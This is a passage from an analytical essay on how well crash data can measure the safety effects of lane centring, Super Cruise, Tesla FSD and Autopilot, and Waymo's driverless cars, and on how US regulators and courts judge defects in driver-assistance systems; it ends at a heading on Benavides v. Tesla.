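Even a very good lane-centring system could prevent only a small share of crashes. People use it mainly on motorways, which are already the safest roads. American interstates carried 26% of miles driven in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. Cicchino reports that rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates, the kinds that steering and speed control could address, made up 6% of all police-reported crashes that year.

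The system also has to be on. The share of all crashes that it could prevent is

*6% × share of motorway miles with the system on × share of target crashes it prevents while on*

If drivers used the system for half their motorway miles, it could affect at most 3% of crashes. If it prevented a fifth of those, total crashes would fall by 0.6%. At the 18% use that GM found for Super Cruise, the total would fall by only 0.2%. Emergency braking and lane departure prevention already stop some of these crashes, so the most the system could prevent is lower still. However, the 6% is a share of crashes, not deaths, and crashes at motorway speed are more likely to kill, so the share of lives saved could be larger.

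Effects this small are very hard to detect in crash records. If researchers compared all police-reported crashes in two equal fleets, one with the system and one without, they would need more than 400,000 crashes in each fleet to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.6% reduction. If they counted only target crashes on motorways, which the same system would reduce by 10%, they would need about 1,400 in each fleet.

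Cicchino restricted her analysis in this way but had only 73 motorway rear-end crashes by Rogues with ProPILOT, and 422 by Rogues with emergency braking alone. Judging by the width of her confidence interval, she could reliably detect only a reduction of about 35% or more. If owners used ProPILOT for half their motorway miles, it would have had to prevent 70% of these crashes while on to produce a reduction that large, so her analysis would probably have missed a realistic benefit.

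Emergency braking avoids most of this problem because drivers leave it on and it works on many kinds of road. But its effect looks much smaller when all property damage claims are counted. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that HLDI found 13% fewer of these claims for cars with emergency braking alone. This is consistent with PARTS's figure of about half for rear-end crashes if roughly a quarter of the claims come from such crashes and the feature has no effect on the rest.

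Partial automation can prevent at most all of its target crashes, but it could more than double them or cause crashes of other kinds. The BMW interval extends to 17% more motorway lane departures among cars with the system. If owners had it on for only 18% of their motorway miles, an increase that large would mean a crash rate nearly twice as high while it was on. This is an unlikely value at the unfavourable end of the interval, but the records do not exclude it.

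### Eight crashes with Super Cruise

Unlike the Nissans and BMWs, GM's cars transmit data about when their partial automation, Super Cruise, is on. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), which GM paid for and helped to write, used these data. It compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs that had the same crash avoidance features without it.

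The researchers identified 2,351 crashes involving these cars in police reports from 12 states. Only 276 were of a useful kind and on a road where Super Cruise works, and only 18 of those involved a car that had it. Eleven of the 18 were crashes that the system might affect. GM could establish whether it was on in eight of those, and it was on in one. In that crash, a rear-end collision, Super Cruise had stopped driving normally near the point of impact, but the researchers could not tell whether it had contributed.

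Super Cruise was on for about 18% of the driving, so if it made no difference, it should have been on in about 18% of the crashes. It was on in one of eight, or 12.5%. Leslie and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only eight crashes they were unlikely to find one. If the system had doubled the crash rate while it was on, there would still have been about a 25% chance of seeing at most one crash with it on. If it had halved the rate, the chance of seeing at least one such crash would have been more than 50%.

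They also compared all the cars that had Super Cruise with those that did not, whether or not it was on. Among Cadillac CT6 saloons on roads where the system works, seven of the 12 cars in same-direction sideswipes had Super Cruise, compared with the four expected from its share of the fleet. In a more detailed analysis, the odds of a sideswipe were 1.85 times as high for Super Cruise cars, with an interval of 0.63 to 5.44. When the researchers used crashes on other roads as the baseline, the figure fell to 1.07. Super Cruise cars seem to have had more sideswipes everywhere, so the system is unlikely to be the cause. Cicchino's slow-road check weakened an apparent benefit in the same way.

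The odds of a rear-end crash were about 40% lower for cars with Super Cruise, but the intervals were even wider. The researchers also wanted to adjust for fatigue and alcohol, but the police reports contained too little data. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether Super Cruise helps or harms tired drivers in particular.

Leslie and colleagues calculated how many crashes a conclusive study would need, assuming that the system cuts relevant crashes by 20% while it is on and that half the cars in the comparison have it.

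| Share of suitable miles with the system on | Visible reduction in crashes | Crashes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4,951 |
| 40% | 8% | 1,251 |
| 100% | 20% | 201 |

If only a quarter of the cars had the system, the first of these figures would rise to 14,542. Their largest test of this kind used 73 crashes. If people used the system twice as much, the number of crashes needed would fall by about three-quarters, so knowing when it was on would help far more than adding a few more states.

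### Newer cars and better mileage data

The Nissans and BMWs in these studies are now seven to 13 years old, and Cicchino notes that their systems do not represent those the two companies sell today. The PARTS data include cars up to model year 2023. Compared with cars that had no lane features, cars with lane departure warning and prevention had 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single car left the road, and cars that also had lane centring had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. Adding lane centring made no clear difference in either case.

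Among crashes with serious or fatal injuries, only the cars with lane centring had a statistically significant reduction, of 12% (interval 0.9% to 21.2%). This is weak evidence that lane centring itself reduces the worst crashes, because the interval nearly reaches zero and a significant result in one group does not show that it did better than a group without one. The overall figures may also miss a benefit on motorways, because cars leave the road disproportionately in rural areas, often on roads where few people use lane centring. PARTS found no significant change in the effect of the lane features between older and newer model years.

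In a study of Mazda's features, HLDI (2025) found that claims generally fell further as the company added more advanced crash avoidance systems. None of the bundles the study lists includes lane centring, so the results support emergency features and adaptive cruise control but are not evidence for or against partial automation.

LeBlanc and colleagues found that drivers of newer Super Cruise cars changed lanes 54% to 75% less often with the system on. Fewer lane changes mean fewer chances to sideswipe another vehicle. But as with the hard-braking comparison, drivers in a hurry may leave the system off, and lane changes are only a proxy for crashes.

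Mileage records are also improving. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) combined data transmitted by cars with mileage from dealers, for two classes of vehicle. This measures how far each car has travelled more directly than estimating it from how often the car was struck. To determine how partial automation affects crashes, researchers would also need to know which of those miles people drove with the system on.

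These newer studies therefore reach much the same result as those of older cars. Emergency braking has a large and well-measured benefit, while any effect of partial automation is too small, or too poorly measured, to distinguish from zero. The main obstacle to measuring that effect is now a lack of data on when the feature was on, rather than a lack of crashes. PARTS already has 16,570 road departures by cars with lane centring, but no carmaker gave it this data. GM looked it up for eight of its own cars without breaching the states' privacy agreements, so carmakers whose cars transmit such data could do the same on a much larger scale.

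## Crashes per mile: company figures, federal reports and driverless cars

There is little data on when partial automation is on, and Tesla is the main exception. It publishes crash rates for the miles its customers drive with the system running. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) calls Tesla's reports the only national source of such rates. The reports appear to show an enormous benefit, but its size depends heavily on what Tesla compares its cars with.

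Tesla's current figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and come from crash data its cars transmit. The company counts a "major collision" when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. It then divides the miles driven with FSD on by the number of these collisions. In November 2025 there were 715 major collisions in 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). By mid-2026 the rate was one every 5.3 million, Electrek reports. The table compares that figure with Tesla's three baselines, as given in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

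| Baseline | Miles per major collision | How many times further FSD goes |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without crash avoidance systems | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with crash avoidance systems | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

### Problems with the US average

To estimate the US average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed although their airbags never deployed, so the baseline includes crashes too mild to count in Tesla's own total.

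The federal data also include airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used them to check an earlier Tesla claim that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. When he counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the ratio fell to about three, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). A similar correction would reduce today's figure of eight to about 2.4.

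Teslas are also newer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so automatic emergency braking is far less common among American vehicles as a whole. This could matter a good deal, since in Tesla's own table its manually driven cars with crash avoidance systems go 2.6 times as far between major collisions as those without. Other differences between the older and newer Teslas probably account for some of that gap.

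The federal sources also do not separate motorways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla split the US average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in the same way. Its US average for motorways therefore depends partly on data from its own cars.

Koopman concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that none of the headline claims withstood scrutiny. That is fair for the comparison with the US average. But the comparison with Tesla's own manually driven cars, which Tesla describes as the most direct and statistically valid, is much harder to dismiss.

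### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

The best version of that comparison is in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company compiled to win approval for FSD in Europe. It gives crashes and miles by road type in North America for January to October 2025, and Tesla checked the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The FSD figures cover cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer. The manual figures in the table are for cars with crash avoidance systems.

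| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
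| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |

The bottom row exaggerates the benefit because drivers use FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarest. At the manual crash rate for each type of road, the miles people drove with FSD would have produced about 752 major collisions. Drivers using FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer.

Tesla acknowledges that it could not also adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that these may affect when people switch FSD on. Its quarterly figures suggest that weather may matter. On highways, manually driven Teslas had 0.24 major collisions per million miles in January to March 2025 and 0.19 in the following six months, while the FSD rate rose from 0.09 to 0.12. FSD's highway advantage therefore fell from 60% to 38%. This could happen if drivers turned FSD off in snow and heavy rain, so that more winter crashes counted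 as manual ones. However, the winter figure comes from only 25 FSD crashes, and in October, the last month of data, both rates were high.

Hardware 4 cars are also newer than much of the Tesla fleet, and people who pay for FSD may drive differently from those who don't.

The five-second rule probably also makes FSD look safer than it is. At 70 mph a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, so if a driver takes over 200 metres before a crash, Tesla counts it as a manual crash even if FSD created the danger. NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. Reclassifying crashes would barely change the manual rate, which is based on 12,668 collisions, but would change the FSD rate a lot. If, for example, 100 crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD went off, counting them against FSD would cut its advantage from 49% to about 35%. A 30-second window has the opposite fault, because it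 would count crashes against FSD when drivers took over to leave the motorway and then made their own mistake. Tesla could publish counts for both windows.

If FSD had no effect on crashes, the conditions in which people choose to use it would have to be about half as dangerous as other driving on the same type of road. That is possible, since drivers strongly prefer to use such systems in light traffic, but they would have to be very selective. These figures are the best evidence so far that a supervised system can prevent crashes, though the true reduction is probably smaller than 49%.

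Tesla could test whether FSD reduces crashes by giving it free to a random group of owners and comparing all their driving, with the system on or off, with that of owners who were not offered it. If the first group used FSD for 30% of its miles and FSD halved the rate of major collisions on those miles, the group's total would fall by 15%. Tesla would need about 1.4 billion miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. At 1,000 miles a month per car, that is about 470,000 cars in each group for three months, from a US fleet of more than three million.

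Several of the researchers Reuters interviewed objected that Tesla is comparing human drivers with other human drivers who have FSD. This is the right comparison under the net-benefit standard, but it cannot support a claim about FSD alone. In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company almost felt comfortable allowing people to text while driving. The crash record provides very little evidence about what would happen if drivers stopped watching the road, because it comes from drivers who were supposed to be watching.

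### Fewer fatigue warnings with FSD

Tesla's dossier also has data on fatigue, which are more favourable to driver assistance than the results of most experiments. In a sample of highway driving in 2025, the cars' driver monitoring recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with FSD on and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving. That is 0.44 events per 1,000 miles with FSD, about a third of the manual rate of 1.34. Tesla argues that FSD makes driving less demanding, so people stay more alert.

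This matches what owners say but conflicts with the NASA and Oldenburg simulator results. The way the car detects drowsiness may partly explain the difference. Tesla describes its drowsiness warning as a response to "fatigued driving patterns". If drifting within the lane is one of those patterns, a car that steers itself would remove that sign while the driver stayed just as sleepy. The comparison also doesn't control for time of day or trip length, and the sample covers only about 0.1% of the year's FSD highway miles.

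Part of the effect could still be real. Drivers using FSD get alerts when they look away from the road, and these may rouse them before they become drowsy enough to trigger a fatigue warning. The benefit would then come from the monitoring, which carmakers could also provide in cars driven by hand.

### Goodall's correction of the Autopilot figures

Before FSD, Tesla made the same kind of claim for Autopilot, which drivers used almost entirely on freeways. In its quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, Teslas averaged 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on. Teslas driven by hand with crash avoidance systems averaged 48.7, so Autopilot appeared to cut crashes by 43%.

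Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, corrected this for road type. He used a naturalistic study of the same car models to estimate how much of each kind of driving was on freeways. After the correction, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10%.

An invented road mix shows how so large a difference can nearly disappear. Suppose people driving by hand have 29 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 62 on other roads, and do 40% of their driving on freeways. Their overall rate is then

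*0.40 × 29 + 0.60 × 62 = 48.8*

Autopilot users do 95% of their driving on freeways. If they crashed exactly as often as manual drivers on each kind of road, their rate would be

*0.95 × 29 + 0.05 × 62 = 30.7*

The actual Autopilot rate of 27.6 is only 10% below that. Most of the apparent benefit came from the roads.

Goodall also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's owners would raise the reported crash rates by 11%, because fewer of them are in the age groups that crash most. This adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public. Koopman and Widen wrongly cite it as an estimate that Autopilot users crashed 11% more with the system on than off.

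A similar correction reduces FSD's advantage much less, from 61% to 49%. This may be because FSD is a better system, or because the remaining differences in weather, traffic and drivers are larger.

In January 2023 Tesla revised its old reports, merging the two manual categories, with and without crash avoidance systems, into one called "not using Autopilot technology". Tesla said it had found duplicate records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. For the same 11 quarters, the Autopilot rate barely changed, from 27.6 to 27.0, but the new manual rate averaged 71.3, compared with 48.7 for cars with crash avoidance systems. Autopilot's apparent advantage therefore grew from 43% to 62%, almost entirely because the manual rate used for comparison was higher.

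Goodall could not reconcile the new baseline with the two rates it replaced. In eight of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both, which is impossible for an average unless the underlying counts also changed. In one quarter where the merged rate did fall between the two, it implied that people had driven more than six times as far without crash avoidance systems as with them. That is hard to believe, because automatic emergency braking in a Tesla turns back on at the start of every drive. He suggested that some crashes and miles with crash avoidance systems were missing from the data, but could not confirm it.

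Tesla's latest reports make his doubts look justified. They again separate manual driving in cars with crash avoidance systems from manual driving in cars without them, which accounts for only about 0.6% of the manual miles. The rate for cars with those systems is about 45 major collisions per 100 million miles, close to the 48.7 Tesla reported before the revision.

### What federal crash reports contain and omit

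American regulators collect their own reports of crashes involving automation, but cannot turn them into crash rates. Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes. For partial automation, they must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, or an airbag fired. Earlier versions of the order also covered crashes in which a vehicle only needed towing. The current files run from 16 June 2025, when the order last changed, to 15 May 2026.

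Companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them. If one carmaker's cars have 380 crashes in 1.9 billion miles and another's have five in 10 million, the first has 76 times as many crashes, but the second's crash rate is two and a half times as high.

The counts also depend on how well each company detects its crashes. Some carmakers receive data from the car within moments of an airbag firing. Others learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the automation was on. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one detected 95 while the other heard about 20, the first would look almost five times as dangerous. For this reason, NHTSA warns against treating the files as representative, and a high or low total reveals little about a system's safety.

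Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of a crash report as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. Withholding the account matters most because the account is often the only way to tell whether the system erred, the driver erred or another car was at fault. Kidd (2024), in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, reported that companies had redacted more than 80% of the accounts of crashes with partial automation.

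In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to close these gaps, in a letter published by Markey's office (2026). They want companies to report miles driven, numbers of vehicles, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also want reports of some incidents that are not crashes, such as passing a stopped school bus. They wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes, and asked whether its automatic reporting misses crashes that destroy a car's communications. Missing those crashes would make Tesla look better against the US average, but it would distort the comparison with manually driven Teslas only if the share missed were different with FSD on.

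According to the letter, NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The order can serve that reasonable purpose without mileage, but a regulator deciding whether a cluster of crashes is unusual also needs to know how much driving produced it. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA for monthly mileage by location, a single record for each crash and an end to redacting whole crash accounts. It also asked for the level of automation in use immediately before impact, which would reduce the argument over whether to use a five-second or 30-second window.

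Mileage alone would not be enough to judge partial automation. Carmakers would need to report it by type of road, and do the same for their manually driven cars. Otherwise people could misread the federal data in the same way as the 43% claim for Autopilot.

### How IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

Federal reports have been more useful for driverless cars because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), an IIHS study, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

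Teoh and colleagues spent most of their effort making crashes of driverless cars comparable with those of human drivers. Until June 2025 operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, including a car struck by a parking gate, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers began with 1,692 federal records covering all companies from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable account. That left 736.

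The three researchers read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had been an ordinary one without costly sensors. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where no two did. They considered 159 of the 736 crashes reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles in total, were involved in 64 of the 159.

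The human rate comes from police records of about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles. It excludes interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time.

*Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles*

*Human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222 billion miles = 4.06 per million miles*

The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

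The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 372 crashes before the researchers applied the reasonable-person test. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than human drivers, while counting only the 25 the researchers were sure about would give 0.5, or 88% fewer.

But they would have had to misjudge about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they rejected for the company to match the human rate. As a check, they looked for any mention of police involvement in the federal records. Across all companies, they found it in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of those they rejected. Adding 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would bring its total to about 113, which is still 44% below the human rate.

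Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower overall, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo's cars may also have driven more on slow streets, and the human rate includes lorries and motorcycles. Still, outsiders made this comparison and explained each step, which provides much of the transparent analysis that Liu had found missing, although Waymo still supplies the mileage.

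Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), responded in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths caused by human drivers. For Waymo, this is a strong argument against expecting perfection, because its mistakes can now be compared with a matched human rate.

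The argument does not extend to partial automation. A Waymo car drives itself for the whole trip, so no one can switch it off when conditions become difficult and leave the crash to be counted as a human one. Waymo also decides where its cars operate, whereas owners can use FSD wherever they like. Waymo's 50 million miles included no freeways, while highways made up 63% of FSD's miles, so the roads hardly overlap. Most importantly, a supervised system depends on the supervisor's attention, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also points out.

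Even for Waymo, Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for cars with a person supervising. These cars had 25 of the company's 89 police-reportable crashes, but Waymo publishes mileage only for cars without a driver.

### Why deaths take so many miles to compare

No one died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars during the study period, but 50 million miles is too few to show much about their risk of fatal crashes. In the human data, vehicles were involved in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 1.1 such involvements in 50 million miles, and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

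*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), explains why a fleet with no deaths must still cover about three times the distance that people drive per death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than theirs. If deaths happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is e^(−*r* × *m*), which falls to 5% when *r* × *m* is about 3. On the city streets in the IIHS data, this means about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

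To have an 80% chance of showing a reduction *s* with 95% confidence, a fleet has to drive far enough that human drivers would have had about

*6.2 × (1 − s) ÷ s²*

deaths or crashes over the same distance. That is 124 for a 20% reduction and 12 for a 50% reduction. The table turns these into miles for events of different rarity, treating the human rate as known exactly.

| Event | Human rate | Miles to show a 20% reduction | Miles to show a 50% reduction |
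|---|---|---|---|
| Road death | 1 per 84 million miles | 10.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Major collision, manually driven Tesla with crash avoidance systems | 1 per 2.2 million miles | 270 million | 27 million |
| Police-reported crash on city streets | 1 per 246,000 miles | 31 million | 3 million |

Waymo's 50 million miles were enough to compare rates of ordinary crashes but far too few to compare death rates. Using injuries or airbag crashes instead assumes that a system that reduces these will reduce deaths by a similar proportion. This is plausible but uncertain, because deaths are concentrated in a few kinds of crash, such as those at high speed or involving pedestrians, and a system could be good at avoiding common crashes but bad at avoiding these.

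Tesla has much more driving data. FSD covered 1.9 billion miles in the ten months of data in its European dossier, seven times the distance needed to show a 20% reduction in major collisions. By early 2026 its total was more than 8 billion miles, nearly enough to show a 20% reduction in deaths.

At that scale, the choice of baseline is a bigger problem than chance. The calculation requires knowing how often people would have died on the same trips without FSD. The national death rate is a poor guide, because most FSD miles are on highways, where deaths per mile are lower, and in cars much newer than average. If the right baseline were 30% below the national rate, a system that made no difference would appear to cut deaths by 30%, and another 10 billion miles would narrow the uncertainty without correcting that error.

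## How regulators and courts judge a system that sometimes fails

Regulators and courts have to judge driver-assistance systems without waiting for another 10 billion miles of data. In the United States, a carmaker can sell partial automation without prior approval. If the system proves dangerous, NHTSA can press for a recall and injured people can sue. NHTSA and the courts mostly compare the system with a safer version of the same system. They do not require it to be flawless, and in defect cases they do not quite apply the net-benefit standard either.

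### What American law counts as a defect

American carmakers must tell owners about safety defects and repair them free of charge. The 1966 law that requires this defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, but does not specify how much risk is unreasonable. *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975) was the first appeals court opinion on the question. GM had fitted a three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks in the early 1960s, and some of the wheels broke. The government argued that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks loaded within the weight limits in the owner's manual, and blamed owners who had put heavy campers on their trucks.

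The court rejected both positions. It held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes any misuse the carmaker could reasonably foresee. GM's lawyer had conceded that everybody knew people sometimes overloaded trucks. But a carmaker can defend itself by proving that the failures came from gross, unforeseeable abuse. Parts that simply wear out, such as tyres, are not defective. Leventhal found that Congress had chosen the word "unreasonable" to allow a "commonsense" weighing of safety against cost, so carmakers do not have to build parts that never fail. The court sent the case back for a trial on how badly owners had overloaded the trucks.

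Even a small number of failures can be significant. In one case, GM had fitted 810,000 wheels, and owners had reported 436 broken ones. The government's statistician projected 1,503, but even that is only about one in 540. In a later case, *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said the number only has to be more than trivial.

A system can fail the defect test even if it saves lives overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year would die on certain roads without a system, 80 die with the system as sold, and 70 would die if the carmaker made a cheap change to it. The net-benefit standard compares 80 with 100, so the system stays on the road. The defect test in effect compares 80 with 70, so the carmaker must make the change. Both conclusions are correct, because a recall usually repairs a system rather than removing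 it.

How the law treats foreseeable misuse matters even more for partial automation. A carmaker that could have expected many drivers to stop watching the road cannot escape liability by pointing out that the manual told them to watch it. This rule guards against what Demsetz called the "people could be different" fallacy.

### A rule that accepts some failures

NHTSA also writes standards that every new car must meet, and here it does count total harm and benefit. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on nearly all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. The agency put the cost at about $350 million a year,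 or some $23 a vehicle. Even without counting the injuries prevented, that is just under $1 million per life saved, and the US transport department values preventing a death at more than $10 million.

Most new cars already had automatic emergency braking when NHTSA announced its rule requiring it, so much of the rule's benefit comes from making the braking work better. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in the dark. But they only have to pass a fixed set of tests on a dry track, so a car can pass them all and still fail to detect a vehicle turning across its path at a junction or a pedestrian in heavy rain. NHTSA approved the rule because the braking prevents far more harm than it causes, although the agency knew that some crashes would still happen.

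The rules also allow some needless braking. In one test the car drives over a steel plate, and in another it drives between two parked cars. In both, the system must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration, roughly a quarter to a third of a full emergency stop. The tests do not limit how often a car may brake for nothing in ordinary traffic, so a system tuned to pass the crash tests might brake too readily elsewhere. NHTSA can still investigate such a system for a defect.

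Carmakers objected to the required speeds. In November 2024, after considering several petitions, NHTSA amended the rule to clarify the requirements for warnings and correct a test. It refused the other requests and kept the deadline of September 1, 2029, with exceptions for some small manufacturers. In January 2025 the carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court. That month NHTSA also delayed the amendment's effective date.

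No comparable federal standard covers lane centring or the monitoring of drivers who use it. NHTSA therefore judges partial automation mainly through its authority over vehicle defects, after the cars are on the road.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot followed a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S drove into a lorry crossing a highway. NHTSA closed it without identifying a pattern of defects, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. It also reported in January 2017 that crashes in Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after the company added automated steering. The consultancy Quality Control Systems later sued for the data and found that the mileage before the steering was installed was missing or incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. That figure comes from a small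 part of the fleet and may be no more reliable than the first, but the episode gives regulators good reason to distrust a headline crash rate.

The second investigation began in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving emergency vehicles that had stopped on the road. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by August 2023 investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, drawing on video, data logs and Tesla's own accounts. They sorted the crashes as follows.

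| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involved FSD Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Investigators could not tell | 131 | 4 |
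| Other | 37 | 0 |

The investigators excluded 377 of the 956 crashes (39%) because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or there was too little evidence. A simple count of crashes "involving Autopilot" would have included all of them.

The case centred on the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. At 70 mph a car covers about 155 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in about 120 metres. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake, or braked less than a second before impact.

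Earlier in the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported, NHTSA found that drivers in many of the crashes had their hands on the wheel, as the car required, but still took no action. The car's check for hands on the wheel had not detected their inattention. Investigators thought Autopilot discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving because it switched off its steering when they adjusted the wheel. They compared it with rival systems and called Tesla an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few limits on where the system could operate. They also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

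These findings have no comparison group. Drivers who hit stopped vehicles while steering by hand are usually inattentive too, and investigators would probably find late braking in most of those crashes as well. Tesla was relying on drivers to catch the system's errors, and the 82% shows that they often failed to, but it does not show that Autopilot made them less attentive.

### Why a claimed benefit did not settle the matter

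Throughout the investigation, Tesla published figures showing far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on. NHTSA had practical reasons not to rely on them. Tesla learns of a crash only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and in most cases only if an airbag or similar device fires. In 2021, airbags fired in 18% of crashes reported to police. Investigators found crashes with Autopilot on that the cars had never reported to Tesla. NHTSA looked at how each crash happened and whether the driver could have avoided it. It did not compare the number of Tesla crashes with other carmakers' totals, because companies differ so much in how they detect crashes.

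The legal answer would have been the same even if perfect data had shown that Autopilot halved crashes. Drivers would still have been hitting visible vehicles after the car had treated a hand on the wheel as proof of attention, and better monitoring could have prevented some of those crashes without giving up any of the benefit. NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. That wording closely follows the test in Leventhal's opinion.

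In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with automated steering. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended automated steering for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to NHTSA, Tesla had updated about 90% of the cars by its report for the first quarter of 2024.

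In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether Tesla's update was an adequate remedy, and listed 20 crashes. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have closed this inquiry. A randomised rollout, which carmakers could run, would have answered the question within months. Tesla sent the update to everyone instead, so investigators again have to judge the update from crashes.

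### Benavides v. Tesla

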